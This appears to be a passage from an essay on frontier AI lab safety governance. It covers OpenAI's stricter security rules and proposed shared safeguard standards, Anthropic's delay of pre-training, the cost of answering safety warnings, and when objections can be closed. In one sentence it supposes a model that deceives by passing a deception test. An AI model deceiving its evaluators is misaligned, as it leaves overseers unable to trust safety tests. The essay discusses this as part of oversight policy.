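OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. Its stricter security rules also caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A lab that takes such precautions may fall behind less careful competitors, so OpenAI proposed shared standards under which every lab would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed set limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI left open who would enforce them. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and said no safety incident had prompted the decision. If so, a lab has accepted a substantial delay without being forced to by an accident, though new test results could have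 prompted it as easily as an argument.

Answering every warning takes much less time than acting on every one. The theorist in the example gave 220 warnings about 1,000 plans, and 190 were false alarms. If each written answer took two working days, answering them all would take two people about a year. If the lab instead delayed every plan that drew a warning by two weeks, the delays to safe plans alone would total 380 weeks, though many would overlap.

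Some arguments can go on forever. If a model passes a test for deception, a theorist can reply that a better deceiver would have passed it too. The reply may be correct, but a lab that had to settle it before every run would never start one. Managers could close an objection for the current model and reopen it when someone offers a new argument, new evidence appears, or a model reaches the next level of capability. The conditions that OpenAI writes into its risk justifications could serve as triggers. OpenAI has also committed to deciding every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, but that is too slow to be the only trigger, because the company had built and rejected a successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing it.
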